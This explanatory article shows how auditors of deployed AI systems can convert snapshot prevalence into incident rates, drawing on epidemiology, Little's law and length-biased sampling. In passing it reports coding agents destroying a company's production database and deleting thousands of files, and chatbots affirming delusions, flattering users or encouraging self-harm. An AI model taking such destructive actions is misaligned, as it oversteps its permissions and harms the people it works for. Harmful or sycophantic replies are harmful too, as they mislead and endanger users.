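# Estimating incident rates from point-in-time audits of deployed AI systems

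## What does a snapshot audit measure, and how does it differ from an incident rate?

A snapshot audit inspects the AI sessions in progress at one moment, or a random sample of single messages or tool calls (actions an AI agent takes, such as running a command or editing a file). The auditor looks for a defined problem, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, and reports the share of sessions that show it. Epidemiologists call this a prevalence. Developers and regulators often want an incidence instead, meaning the number of new incidents per hour or the fraction of all sessions that eventually go wrong. The two can differ a lot because a snapshot is more likely to catch sessions and incidents that last a long time, just as long-stay patients make up a larger share of the people in a hospital ward on a given day than of its admissions. Most methods for estimating incidence from prevalence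 come from medicine, which has dealt with this problem for decades.

### The terms

A session is a connected run of interaction between a user or task and an AI system, such as one conversation with a chatbot or one coding job that an agent works through. An episode is a stretch of time during which the defined problem is present in a session. If a chatbot starts agreeing with a user's delusion at 2:10 and keeps doing so until 3:10, the episode has its onset at 2:10 and lasts an hour. It counts as one incident, however many messages it includes.

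Doctors use much the same unit. *Calculating incidence rates and prevalence proportions* (Spronk, Korevaar and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 1.2 million Dutch general-practice patients to count "episodes of illness", which run from the onset of symptoms to their complete resolution. To separate a new episode of a long-lasting but curable condition from the continuation of an old one, the study required 52 weeks without a visit to the doctor. For acute rheumatic fever, the convention is more than 90 days since the previous episode, according to *Standardization of Epidemiological Surveillance of Acute Rheumatic Fever*. An auditor of chatbots has to choose a similar rule, such as ten clean messages in a row, and a looser or stricter rule will change the number of incidents counted even if the chatbot's behavior is the same.

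Four measures build on these units:

- Point prevalence is the share of ongoing sessions that are in an episode at a given moment. An auditor who freezes every live chat at noon, and finds the chatbot affirming a delusion in 3 out of every 1,000, has measured a point prevalence of 0.3%.
- Period prevalence is the share of users or sessions with an episode at any time in a stated window. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, quote one from OpenAI: in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. (The episode there is a state of the user, and the model may well have responded properly.)
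- Incidence rate is the number of onsets per unit of time, either for the whole deployment or per session-hour at risk, meaning an hour of session time in which no episode is already under way. Unauthorised deletions per 1,000 hours of coding-agent work would be an incidence rate.
- Cumulative incidence is the share of sessions started that have an episode at some point before they end. Of all the coding jobs that began on Monday, it is the fraction in which the agent deleted something it should not have touched before the job was over.

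These measures can give very different figures for the same events. In an example from the training textbook of the CDC, the US public-health agency, ten of 20 people fall ill over about 15 months. Four fall ill within the year under study, and 18 people are alive at its midpoint, so the incidence rate is 22 new cases per 100 people. Seven of those 18 are ill on the midpoint date, so the point prevalence is 39%. All ten are ill at some time during the year, so the period prevalence is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

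The gap is just as large in real records. Spronk and colleagues found that, among the most common long-lasting conditions, the one-year period prevalence exceeded the point prevalence by between 58% (depressive disorder) and 207% (tobacco abuse). Changing the denominator of the incidence rate altered their results by at most 15%. So a reader of an AI audit should find out whether its percentage refers to a moment or a week before worrying about how the auditor counted the time at risk.

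### A worked deployment

In a hypothetical deployment, 1,000,000 short sessions of 3 minutes and 10,000 long sessions of 5 hours begin each hour. The short sessions might be quick questions to a chatbot, and the long ones agent jobs. An episode occupies the last minute of 0.1% of the short sessions and the last hour of 2% of the long ones. The deployment is in a steady state, meaning onset rates and durations stay the same over time.

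The number of sessions in progress at any moment follows from their lengths. The short sessions in progress are those that began in the last three minutes, a twentieth of an hour's starts, or 50,000. The long sessions in progress are those that began in the last five hours, also 50,000. The number of episodes in progress can be calculated the same way. Short sessions produce 1,000 onsets an hour, and only those from the last minute, about 17, are still in progress. Long sessions produce 200 onsets an hour, and all 200 from the last hour are still in progress.

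| | Short sessions | Long sessions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions started per hour | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Sessions ongoing at any moment | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Onsets per hour | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Sessions in an episode at any moment | about 17 | 200 | about 217 |
| Cumulative incidence (share of sessions started) | 0.1% | 2% | 0.119% |
| Point prevalence (share of ongoing sessions) | 0.033% | 0.4% | 0.217% |

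In this deployment, 0.119% of sessions have an incident, but a perfect snapshot audit, one that inspects every live session and makes no errors, returns 0.217%. Reporting 0.217% as the share of sessions with an incident would therefore nearly double the true figure. Multiplying it by the 1,010,000 sessions that start each hour would give about 2,190 incidents an hour, when there are 1,200.

In the last two rows of the table, the snapshot figure is a third of the true share for short sessions and a fifth for long sessions, because an episode is visible only at the end of a session. For the whole deployment, however, the snapshot figure is too high. Long sessions are 1% of the sessions started but half of those ongoing, which more than offsets the underestimate within each group. No fixed correction factor would help, because the error also depends on how long episodes last. If the episodes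 in long sessions lasted one minute instead of an hour, there would still be 1,200 onsets an hour, but the auditor would find only 20 sessions in an episode, or 0.02%, about a sixth of the true share.

The incidence rate is 12 onsets per 1,000 session-hours, because the 100,000 ongoing sessions add up to 100,000 session-hours every hour, and 1,200 incidents begin in that time. Excluding time already spent in episodes barely changes the rate. By this measure, short sessions are more dangerous, with 20 onsets per 1,000 session-hours against 4 for long ones, although a single long session is twenty times as likely to contain an incident. The CDC textbook warns that such rates treat ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten, which is only right if the risk is constant. Here one long session counts the same as a hundred short ones, but the risk is far from constant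 because no incidents begin early in a session.

A longer window lowers the period prevalence of these episodes, whereas it raised the prevalence of disease in the Dutch records. At a single moment, 0.217% of live sessions are in an episode. Over one hour, about 1,417 sessions have an episode at some time (the 217 already in one, plus 1,200 new), out of the 1,110,000 that are live at some time, which is 0.128%. Over a full day the share falls to 0.119%. The Dutch share rose because the patients were mostly the same people all year while new cases kept accumulating. Sessions come and go, so the denominator grows along with the numerator. Counted by user, the AI figure would behave more like the Dutch one, since a regular user has many sessions in a week and counts if any one of them has an episode.

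### Momentary incidents and lasting states

An auditor who checks at a random moment has a reasonable chance of catching the chatbot that affirms a delusion for an hour. Other incidents are much shorter. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. If all 1,200 hourly incidents in the invented deployment lasted nine seconds, a snapshot of 100,000 sessions would catch three of them in progress. If they lasted 103 seconds, the time the coding agent Claude Code allegedly took to delete 48,000 files according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, it would catch about 34.

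An auditor finds momentary incidents through the traces they leave, such as a delete command earlier in the transcript or a missing database. These traces can outlast the incident. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that the disruption at PocketOS went on for hours, and staff had to reconstruct records by hand. An auditor who counts traces is measuring how common the traces are, which depends on both how often agents delete things and how long the traces last.

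A trace in a transcript lasts until the session ends. An audit of live sessions can therefore detect a file deletion for 4 hours and 50 minutes if it happens ten minutes into a five-hour job, but for only ten seconds if it happens ten seconds before the job ends. The cleanest solution is probably to redefine the episode as "a deletion has already occurred in this session", so that it runs from the deletion to the end of the session. Spronk and colleagues did much the same with chronic diseases, giving them a start date but no end date. In the invented deployment, every episode already runs to the end of its session, so both definitions give 217. An auditor who looks only at live sessions cannot observe damage that persists after a session ends, such as the missing car reservations.

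The same behaviour can be classed as momentary or lasting. A single reply that encourages self-harm is momentary. But Mengesha and colleagues describe press reports of people who had confided in chatbots before their suicides, often over thousands of messages, and an auditor could reasonably treat a harmful pattern across such a conversation as one lasting episode. The auditor has to choose before counting, because the choice determines what an incident is and how long it lasts.

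### Why incident databases do not supply the rate

The best-known public database of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Its editors McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call this definition "eventy", which is useful for estimating incidence because the entries are events, not states. But the entries are a small and uneven selection. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the prominent databases rely on voluntary, crowdsourced submissions, and that as of July 2025 the field had no consensus on what an "incident" is.

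A more basic problem is that incident counts have no denominator. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a doubling of reports could mean that systems fail more often, that people detect or report more of the failures, or just that twice as many systems are in use. Even with good records, the choice of denominator is open. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting model outputs, clinical decisions informed by an AI recommendation, or patient encounters in which an AI system is active, and each gives a different rate for the same harms.

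Self-driving cars are the exception, because California requires companies that test them to report both collisions and miles driven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the AI Incident Database with these mandatory reports. The monthly counts correlated weakly (r = 0.12). The researchers also used each source separately to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed on the phase 15% of the time, against about 10% by chance (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.062). This is strong evidence that press-based counts track something other than collisions. The researchers also found that database incidents per month stayed flat while incidents per million miles declined, which they interpret as a sign that growing deployment was holding the count up. The evidence for this is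 weaker, because the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate denominators that nobody publishes. They phrase each question as "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. Their main case concerns US conversations in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the number in which a chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations seeking such support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from about 60% to about 33%, which the count of harmful responses alone would not show.

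The estimate applies OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every chatbot in both years and counts each such user as one conversation, although the paper acknowledges that a user may have several. Because that constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the share, it cancels out. The estimated improvement therefore depends entirely on OpenAI's own figures for how often its models answered well, which the paper extends to competitors. The paper's simulation gives only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

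A snapshot audit avoids this problem because the auditor who finds 217 sessions in an episode also knows that 100,000 were live. But the auditor does not know how many episodes began in the past hour, and cannot work out that number (1,200) from the 217 without some knowledge of how long episodes last.

### When an auditor can simply count

Anyone with complete logs of finished sessions can calculate the incident rate directly, without converting from a snapshot. They read each of an hour's worth of sessions from start to end and find 1,200 with an episode among 1,010,000. Hospitals use both methods. *From Prevalence to Incidence*, a study of infections caught in a Serbian university hospital, compares a one-day survey of the patients then on the wards with a year of continuous surveillance, where the denominator is the patients who entered free of infection. A developer with full logs can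 do the equivalent of the surveillance, but reading a million transcripts an hour requires an automated classifier, which makes errors of its own.

Outside auditors will often have less information. If they can see only live sessions, their audit has the same limits as the one-day survey. If they have a sample of single messages, they cannot tell whether ten flagged messages came from ten incidents or one long one, and sessions with many messages are overrepresented. If transcripts are truncated, a session that looks clean may have gone wrong after the cut. In the invented deployment, an auditor who received the first two minutes of every short session and the first four hours of every long one would have most of the text but find no incidents.

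## How is a prevalence turned into an incidence?

If onset rates and durations are steady, dividing the number of episodes in progress by their average duration gives the number of new episodes per unit of time. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) applies the same calculation to an imagined town where about 25 houses are for sale on any day and a house takes 120 days on average to sell. About 75 houses must then sell each year, which anyone can work out from the classified ads without sales records.

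### Adding up past onsets

An episode is in progress now if it began in the past and has not ended. The number of episodes in progress is the sum, over all past minutes, of the number of onsets in each minute multiplied by the chance that an episode that began then is still going.

In the invented deployment, 20 episodes begin each minute. Five out of six occur in short sessions and last one minute, and the rest occur in long sessions and last an hour. All 20 episodes that began within the last minute are still in progress. Only the long-session episodes remain from the 59 minutes before that, about 3.3 per minute or 197 in total. Every episode that began more than an hour ago has ended, so about 217 are in progress at any moment.

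In symbols, let λ(t − u) be the onset rate at a time u before the snapshot, and S(u) the chance that an episode lasts longer than u. The expected number of episodes in progress at time t is

N(t) = ∫ λ(t − u) S(u) du,

where u runs from zero up to the longest possible duration. If the onset rate is a constant λ, it moves outside the integral, leaving N = λ × ∫ S(u) du. The remaining integral is the mean duration. In the deployment, every episode gets through its first minute, which contributes one minute to the integral. A sixth of them go on for another 59 minutes, which contributes 59/6, or 9.83 minutes. The sum is 10.83 minutes, the same as the ordinary average of 1,000 episodes of one minute and 200 episodes of sixty. So N is 20 onsets a minute times 10.83 minutes, or 217.

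### Little's law

Queueing theorists call this relation Little's law and write it L = λW. The average number of items in a system (L) equals the rate at which they arrive (λ) times the average time each one spends there (W). Earlier work had offered plausibility arguments and proofs for particular kinds of queue. *A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) gave a general proof. It assumes that the averages are finite, that the statistical pattern of arrivals and waiting times does not change over time (stationarity), and a technical condition on arrivals that rules out systems whose long-run arrival rate differs from one run to the next. *Mixed Polling with Rerouting and Applications* (2013) derives the same result from stationarity alone by adding up the users who arrived before a given moment and left after it, much as in the sum above.

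Little left the meaning of "system" open, so the law can apply without an actual queue, as long as the count, the arrivals and the time spent all refer to the same system. An auditor can therefore treat "being in an episode" as the system, with each onset as an arrival and each end as a departure.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because a customer standing in line is also accumulating waiting time. In the same way, each episode in progress adds a minute of episode time every minute. Over a day, the deployment's 28,800 episodes add up to 5,200 hours of episode time. Dividing those hours by the 24 hours in the day gives the average number in progress, 217. Dividing them by the 28,800 episodes gives the mean duration, 10.83 minutes. Because both averages come from the same total, the average number in progress equals the number of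 onsets per hour multiplied by the mean duration in hours.

This argument holds exactly for any period that starts and ends with an empty system, even if arrivals are uneven. Little's example is a supermarket that opens at 7 a.m., closes at 11 p.m. and is busiest in between. But L is then the average number of customers over the whole day. A snapshot audit counts at a single moment, such as noon, and that count equals the daily average only if the system is steady or by chance.

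If a short observation period begins with episodes already in progress, the estimated rate depends on what counts as an arrival. Little's exact version of the law for such periods counts every episode present at the start as an arrival, and counts only the time spent inside the period. An auditor who used this definition while watching the deployment for ten minutes would record 217 existing episodes plus 200 new ones, a rate of 2,500 arrivals an hour. The equation still balances, because the average time inside the period is only 5.2 minutes, but the rate is more than twice the true rate of new incidents. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) counts only tasks that arrive after the period begins, and an auditor should do the same. The equation then no longer balances exactly in a short period, because some episodes begin before it or end after it. Little and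 Graves point out that these end effects become negligible as the period gets longer.

### Onsets per hour

The simplest conversion gives the number of incidents in the whole deployment:

onsets per hour = episodes in progress / mean duration in hours.

If 217 episodes are in progress and they last 10.83 minutes on average, new episodes start at a rate of about 1,200 an hour. The auditor can calculate this without knowing how many sessions are live or how many start. This hourly rate is the figure to use for estimating the total number of people harmed or the staff needed to handle incidents. It is a poor measure of how safe the system is, because it doubles when usage doubles.

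Little also shows that the law holds for each class of item separately. In the deployment, 17 short-session episodes lasting a minute each imply about 1,000 onsets an hour, and 200 long-session episodes lasting an hour each imply 200. An auditor who knows the typical duration within each class can add the two results without using the overall mean of 10.83 minutes. This helps because calculating the overall mean requires knowing how many onsets each class contributes, which is what the auditor wants to find out.

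### Onsets per session-hour at risk

To compare products of different sizes, an auditor needs a rate per unit of exposure. Let P be the point prevalence, D the mean duration of an episode, and I the number of onsets per session-hour at risk. A share 1 − P of live sessions is at risk, so there are I × (1 − P) onsets an hour for each live session. By Little's law, multiplying this by D gives the number of episodes in progress for each live session, which is P. Rearranging gives

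P/(1 − P) = I × D.

The left-hand side is the odds that a live session is in an episode. In the deployment, these odds are 0.00217 and D is 0.181 hours, so I is 12.03 onsets per 1,000 session-hours at risk.

When a problem is rare, 1 − P is close to 1 and the equation shortens to P = I × D, the version that epidemiologists quote most often. Here it gives 12.00 instead of 12.03. The short version understates the rate by exactly the fraction P. *On the Incidence-Prevalence Relation and Length-Biased Sampling* (Addona, Asgharian and Wolfson, 2008) uses a Canadian survey that found dementia in 821 of 10,263 elderly people, or 8%. At that prevalence, the short version would put the rate among people still free of dementia 8% too low. For a chatbot that flattered its users in 40% of live sessions, the rate would be 40% too low. An auditor of a common problem should therefore use the odds.

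The theory behind the odds version comes largely from Keiding's *Age-Specific Incidence and Prevalence* (1991), which treats incidence as an intensity (the chance per unit of time that a healthy person falls ill) and prevalence as a probability. In Keiding's model, individuals enter a population at random times and then move between three states. *Health-illness model revisited*, a set of University of Helsinki lecture slides based on the paper, names the states as healthy, ill and dead, and derives the odds equation for the case where incidence does not vary with age. When incidence does vary with age, as it does in the deployment's long sessions, the equation still holds for the average rate over all time at risk.

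### The share of sessions that go wrong

Cumulative incidence has a close equivalent in hospitals, the number of infections per 100 patients admitted. Rhame and Sudderth (1981), in *Incidence and Prevalence as Used in the Analysis of the Occurrence*, an article on infections that patients catch in hospital, gave the formula that hospital researchers still use:

I = P × LA/(LN − INT).

After submitting the article, they learned of a paper on the same relationship, Freeman and Hutchison's *Prevalence, incidence and duration* (1980), and added a note saying so. In their formula, I is no longer a rate per hour. The symbols translate to AI sessions as follows.

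| Symbol | In a hospital | In an AI audit | Invented deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Infections per patient admitted | Episodes per session started | 0.119% |
| P | Infections so far, active or cured, per patient present | Episodes so far per live session | 0.217% |
| LA | Average stay of all patients | Average length of all sessions | 5.94 minutes |
| LN | Average stay of patients who catch an infection | Average length of sessions with an episode | 52.5 minutes |
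| INT | Average time from admission to first infection, among those infected | Average time from start to first onset, in sessions with an episode | 41.67 minutes |

LN − INT, the average time from onset to the end of the session, is 10.83 minutes. The formula gives 0.217% × 5.94/10.83 = 0.119%, which is the correct share.

Rhame and Sudderth derive the formula by following a single hospital bed through a long succession of patients. The chance that the current occupant has had an infection is the average time a patient spends in the bed after catching one, counting zero for patients who never do, divided by the average stay. In the deployment, a session averages 5.94 minutes, or 356 seconds. The time spent in an episode averages only 0.77 seconds per session, because the great majority of sessions have no incident and count as zero. Dividing 0.77 by 356 gives the prevalence of 0.217%. Among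 sessions with an incident, the time spent in an episode averages 10.83 minutes. Dividing 0.77 seconds by 10.83 minutes gives the share of sessions with an incident, 0.119%, so anyone who knows the prevalence and the average durations of 5.94 and 10.83 minutes can work backwards to that share.

Under the formula, prevalence is higher than the share of sessions that go wrong when the average time left after onset is longer than an average session, and lower when it is shorter. Rhame and Sudderth tabulated 16 published hospital surveys. The eight incidence surveys found between 1.5 and 16.7 infections per 100 patients, with all but one below 7, while the eight prevalence surveys found between 7.6 and 19.7. The surveys mostly covered different hospitals, so they do not test the formula, but the formula predicts this pattern if infected patients stay a long time. Morris, Hensen and colleagues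 (2024), in *The burden of healthcare-associated infections in New Zealand public hospitals 2021*, converted a prevalence of 6.31% into 4.74 infected patients per 100 admissions. The ratio implies that infected patients stayed about a third longer after onset than the average patient stayed in total.

An auditor who borrows the formula needs to check that its duration term matches what the snapshot counts. Rhame and Sudderth counted cured infections as well as active ones, because it is hard to say when an infection is cured, so LN − INT runs until discharge. If an AI audit counts only sessions that are misbehaving during the snapshot, the mean duration of the misbehaviour should replace LN − INT. Suppose that episodes in the deployment's long sessions began at the same point but stopped after ten minutes. A snapshot would find 50 sessions in an episode, or 0.05%, and the mean duration would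 be 2.5 minutes. Using 2.5 minutes gives the correct incidence of 0.119%, whereas using the time to the end of the session, still 10.83 minutes, gives 0.027%.

The definition of a live session also needs checking. Dividing the number of live sessions by the number that start each minute gives LA, which is often the easiest input to obtain. Rhame and Sudderth noticed that many hospitals' daily census included everyone present at any time in the 24 hours, which could turn a true average stay of eight days into nine. A dashboard that counts every session active at any time during a given minute would inflate LA in the same way. For the deployment, it would show about 116,800 live sessions instead of 100,000, making LA 6.94 minutes and the estimated share of sessions with an incident 0.139%, about 17% too high.

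### What the conversion assumes

All three conversions assume a steady state, but only over the period that still affects the snapshot. In the invented deployment, no episode lasts more than an hour, so estimating the number of episodes requires a steady state only for the past hour. The cumulative incidence also depends on the number of live sessions, some of which began nearly five hours ago, so session starts must have been steady for that long. The assumption is therefore more plausible for short chats than for agents that run for days, because traffic may change or the developer may replace the model during that time.

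Little's proof does not require incidents to be independent. Rhame and Sudderth did assume that one patient's infection has little or no effect on another's, and admitted that epidemics violate this. If a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) spreads among users and causes incidents in bursts, the relation still holds on average over many bursts. But an estimate from one snapshot could be far off, because the snapshot might fall in the middle of a burst or between two of them.

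The duration in the formulas has to be the mean. People tend to describe a typical case, which is closer to the median, and the median can differ a lot from the mean. Little and Graves give the example of a maternity ward with five births a day, where 90% of mothers stay two days and the other 10% average seven. The mean stay is 2.5 days, so the ward holds 12.5 mothers on average. Dividing 12.5 by the typical stay of two days would give 6.25 births a day. In the invented deployment, the median episode lasts one minute, and dividing 217 by one minute gives 13,000 onsets an hour, almost eleven times the true number.

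Rare, very long episodes make the mean duration hard to estimate. *Renewal Population Dynamics and their Eternal Family Trees* (2018) considers a queue with unlimited servers, where nobody waits, which is the closest match to episodes in AI sessions. The average number present in such a queue is finite only if the mean service time is finite. If one additional episode began each hour and lasted a week, the snapshot would include 168 more affected sessions, but the median duration would stay at one minute. An auditor who lacked duration data on these long episodes and still used a mean of 10.83 minutes would report about 2,130 onsets an hour instead of the actual 1,201.

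The mean duration must also cover all episodes, including the many that no snapshot catches. Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, describes the law as a link between an average over time (L) and an average over customers (W). Each episode counts once in W, however short it is. The episodes in a snapshot are not a representative sample because, as Addona and colleagues note, longer cases are more likely to be observed. If the auditor followed the 217 episodes to their end, 200 would last an hour and 17 a minute, an average of 55 minutes. Dividing 217 by 55 minutes gives about 234 onsets an hour, a fifth of the true number.

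The same problem affects LA. The sessions live at the snapshot will average 151.5 minutes by the time they end, compared with 5.94 minutes for all sessions started. If both LA and LN − INT came from snapshot durations, the errors would not cancel, and the estimate would be 0.59% of sessions, five times too high.

Rhame and Sudderth were aware of this and suggested attaching a form to the chart of each infected patient in the survey, on which staff would record the discharge date, but they warned that the resulting LN could be too high. Their more rigorous alternative was to follow all patients admitted on several randomly chosen days. For an AI system, this would mean randomly sampling sessions as they start and reading each one to the end. An auditor with that much access could count incidents directly, but even a modest sample from an earlier month might provide durations for later snapshots,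 if durations had not changed since.

In practice, researchers often have to use the cases their survey caught. Vicentini, Bordino and colleagues (2025), in *Application of an updated methodology to estimate the burden of healthcare-associated infections*, applied the formula to a 2022 survey of Italian hospitals. They took LA from hospital records (7.87 days), but measured the length of infections only from onset to the day of the survey, and used the midpoint between the mean and the median of those lengths. They chose the midpoint because analyses by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control had found that it gave the best match between stays measured up to the survey day and the hospitals' average stays. The midpoint does not follow from Little's law, and there is no particular reason to expect it to work for AI sessions, whose lengths can range from seconds to days.

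Finally, a session may have more than one episode. Suppose each affected long session in the deployment had four separate 15-minute episodes instead of one lasting an hour. A snapshot would still include 217 sessions in an episode, but there would now be 1,800 onsets an hour, with a mean duration of 7.22 minutes. Dividing 217 by 7.22 minutes correctly gives 1,800 an hour. Putting 7.22 minutes into the cumulative-incidence formula in place of LN − INT gives 0.178%, or 0.178 episodes per 100 sessions started. The share of sessions with at least one episode is still 0.119%, and to obtain it the auditor has to use the total time an affected session spends in episodes, which still averages 10.83 minutes.

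Rhame and Sudderth counted infections rather than infected patients, because they considered two patients with one infection each as undesirable as one patient with two. Their formula allows for repeats if P and I both count every infection, and if the chance of another infection is the same however many a patient has already had. Their data fit the second condition only roughly. In a Toronto children's hospital, 5.9% of patients caught an infection, 8.2% of those caught a second, and 12.6% of those caught a third. They considered the error minor because so few patients had more than two infections. An auditor of long AI sessions has less reason to assume the error is minor, since a model that has misbehaved once continues from a transcript containing its own misbehaviour, and may well be more likely to misbehave again.

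## Why do long sessions dominate a snapshot, and how is that corrected?

An auditor who looks at a random moment is a hundred times as likely to find a given 300-minute session in progress as a given three-minute one, because the longer session runs a hundred times as long. In the invented deployment, a hundred short sessions start for every long one, so the two effects cancel and each kind makes up half of the snapshot.

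Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. Its best-known example is the inspection paradox, or waiting-time paradox, which textbooks usually explain with buses. Suppose the gaps between buses alternate between 2 and 18 minutes. A passenger who turns up at a random time will probably arrive during a long gap, because long gaps take up 18 of every 20 minutes. The gap the passenger arrives in averages 16.4 minutes, so the average wait is 8.2 minutes, rather than the 5 minutes someone might expect from the average gap of 10. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) explains that the mistake is to treat the gap as chosen at random, when only the moment of arrival is random.

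Addona and colleagues cite work on the problem going back to 1925, but two publications from 1969 gave it much of its modern form. One, by the statistician David Cox, considered the sampling of textile fibres. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) calls his example "now-classic" and adds a more familiar one, in which interviewers at a shopping mall mostly meet people who stay there a long time. *Bayesian Nonparametric Density Estimation under Length Bias* (2015) lists other places where the bias arises, including queues and telephone networks, which are closer to an AI service.

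The other 1969 publication, Zelen and Feinleib's *On the theory of screening for chronic diseases*, modelled diseases that pass through a stage without symptoms, to estimate how much earlier screening finds them. Screening works like a snapshot because it is more likely to find a disease that causes no symptoms for years than one that causes them within weeks. Zelen later applied the same reasoning to everyone living with a disease on a given date, in a chapter of *Probability, Statistics and Modelling in Public Health* (Nikulin, Commenges and Huber, 2006). These patients tend to survive longer than patients in general, so a doctor who judged the disease by them would think it milder than it is. Zelen also showed that the chance of selection is exactly proportional to duration only if new cases arise at a constant rate.

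### How strong the bias is

Let f(x) be the density of durations among all sessions started, μ their mean, and λ the number of sessions that start each minute. Sessions of about x minutes start at a rate of λf(x) a minute, and each stays live for x minutes. By Little's law, λxf(x) of them are live at any moment. The total number of live sessions is λμ. Dividing the first by the second gives the density of durations among live sessions:

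g(x) = x f(x)/μ.

In the deployment, 99% of the sessions started last three minutes and the mean session length is 5.94 minutes, so three-minute sessions make up 3 × 0.99/5.94, or 50%, of the snapshot.

The mean duration of the sessions in a snapshot is the average of x under g, which equals the average of x² among all sessions divided by μ. Because the average of x² is the variance plus μ², this simplifies to

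mean duration in the snapshot = μ(1 + CV²),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If all sessions are equally long, CV is zero and there is no bias. If sessions have the same chance of ending in every minute, their durations follow an exponential distribution, CV is 1, and the sessions in a snapshot last twice as long as sessions in general. The deployment has a standard deviation of 29.4 minutes and a CV of 4.95. The sessions in its snapshot therefore last 25.5 times as long as the average session, about 2.5 hours compared with 5.9 minutes.

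Using the median instead of the mean would not solve the problem, because every percentile of duration in a snapshot is either correct or too high. Arratia and colleagues show that, for any threshold, the share of items above it is at least as high in a length-biased sample as in the population. They also show that the formula for the mean duration in a snapshot holds when both sides are infinite. If a few agents run for so long that durations have a finite mean but infinite variance, the average duration in the snapshot tends to keep rising as the auditor samples more sessions, instead of converging.

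The same formula applies to episodes. In the deployment, 83% of onsets occur in short sessions, but 92% of the episodes in the snapshot are in long ones. Episode durations have a mean of 10.83 minutes and a CV of 2.03, so episodes in the snapshot last on average 1 + CV² = 5.12 times as long as episodes overall, or about 55 minutes. An auditor who uses that 55-minute average in Little's law gets an onset rate of 234 an hour instead of 1,200, which is too low by the same factor. Anyone who knows roughly how much durations vary can therefore estimate the size of the error.

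The bias can also mislead an auditor who reads the transcripts. If nearly all the episodes they find are in agent jobs, they might reasonably advise the developer to concentrate on agents, even though most incidents begin in quick chats.

### Sampling messages or tool calls

The same bias appears when an auditor draws messages at random from a log, except that it depends on the number of messages in a session instead of the session's duration. Each draw is 200 times as likely to come from a session with 1,200 messages as from one with six. If f(n) is now the share of sessions with n messages and μ is the mean number of messages per session, a randomly drawn message comes from a session with n messages with probability nf(n)/μ.

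Suppose short sessions in the deployment have six messages each and long ones have 1,200, with the messages spread evenly over time. The deployment then produces 18 million messages an hour, two-thirds of them in long sessions. An episode covers the last two messages of a short session or the last 240 of a long one, so the 1,200 incidents an hour produce 50,000 messages that show the problem, 96% of them in long sessions.

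| What the auditor draws | Chance of selection | Long sessions' share of sample | Share showing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions live at one moment | Proportional to duration | 50% | 0.217% |
| Messages | Proportional to number of messages | 67% | 0.278% |
| Sessions from a list of starts, read in full | Equal | 1% | 0.119% |

All three percentages are correct for the same deployment in the same hour. If one company audited messages and a competitor with an identical product audited finished sessions, the first company's incident rate would appear more than twice as high. Auditors should therefore state the sampling unit next to the headline figure.

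Sampling users can reverse the bias. Suppose an auditor picks a user at random and then reads one of that user's sessions from the past week. If one user had a single session and another had a hundred, the first user's session is a hundred times as likely to be selected as any given session of the second user's. The sample therefore contains too many sessions from light users. An auditor can avoid this by reading every session of each selected user, but that takes much more reading.

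Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public API, using Claude to classify each call in context. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers could not group the calls into sessions because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests.

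Anthropic lists this bias among the study's limitations. It says deployments with many sequential tool calls are "overrepresented" and gives software engineering, which involves repeated file edits, as the example. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls, but if each coding job involved ten times as many calls as any other job, only about 9% of jobs would be coding jobs.

The bias probably affects the human-oversight figure too. Some form of human involvement was present in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If complex jobs use more calls, as seems likely, the share of jobs with a human in the loop is higher than the 73% measured for calls. (Anthropic also found that Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, which pushes the other way.)

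The 0.8% figure comes from a sample of individual calls, so it does not show how many jobs include an irreversible action. If every job consisted of 40 tool calls, the share of jobs with an irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those calls were all in jobs that did nothing else, to 32%, if no job had more than one.

The same study timed turns in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. A 45-minute turn is 60 times as likely to be in progress at a random moment as a 45-second one.

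These two percentiles do not determine the mean or the CV, but they allow a rough estimate of the bias. If turn lengths followed a lognormal distribution with these percentiles, the mean turn would last about 1.8 minutes, while the turns in a snapshot would average about 10.4 minutes. Turns longer than 45 minutes would make up one in a thousand turns started but about one in 26 turns in progress.

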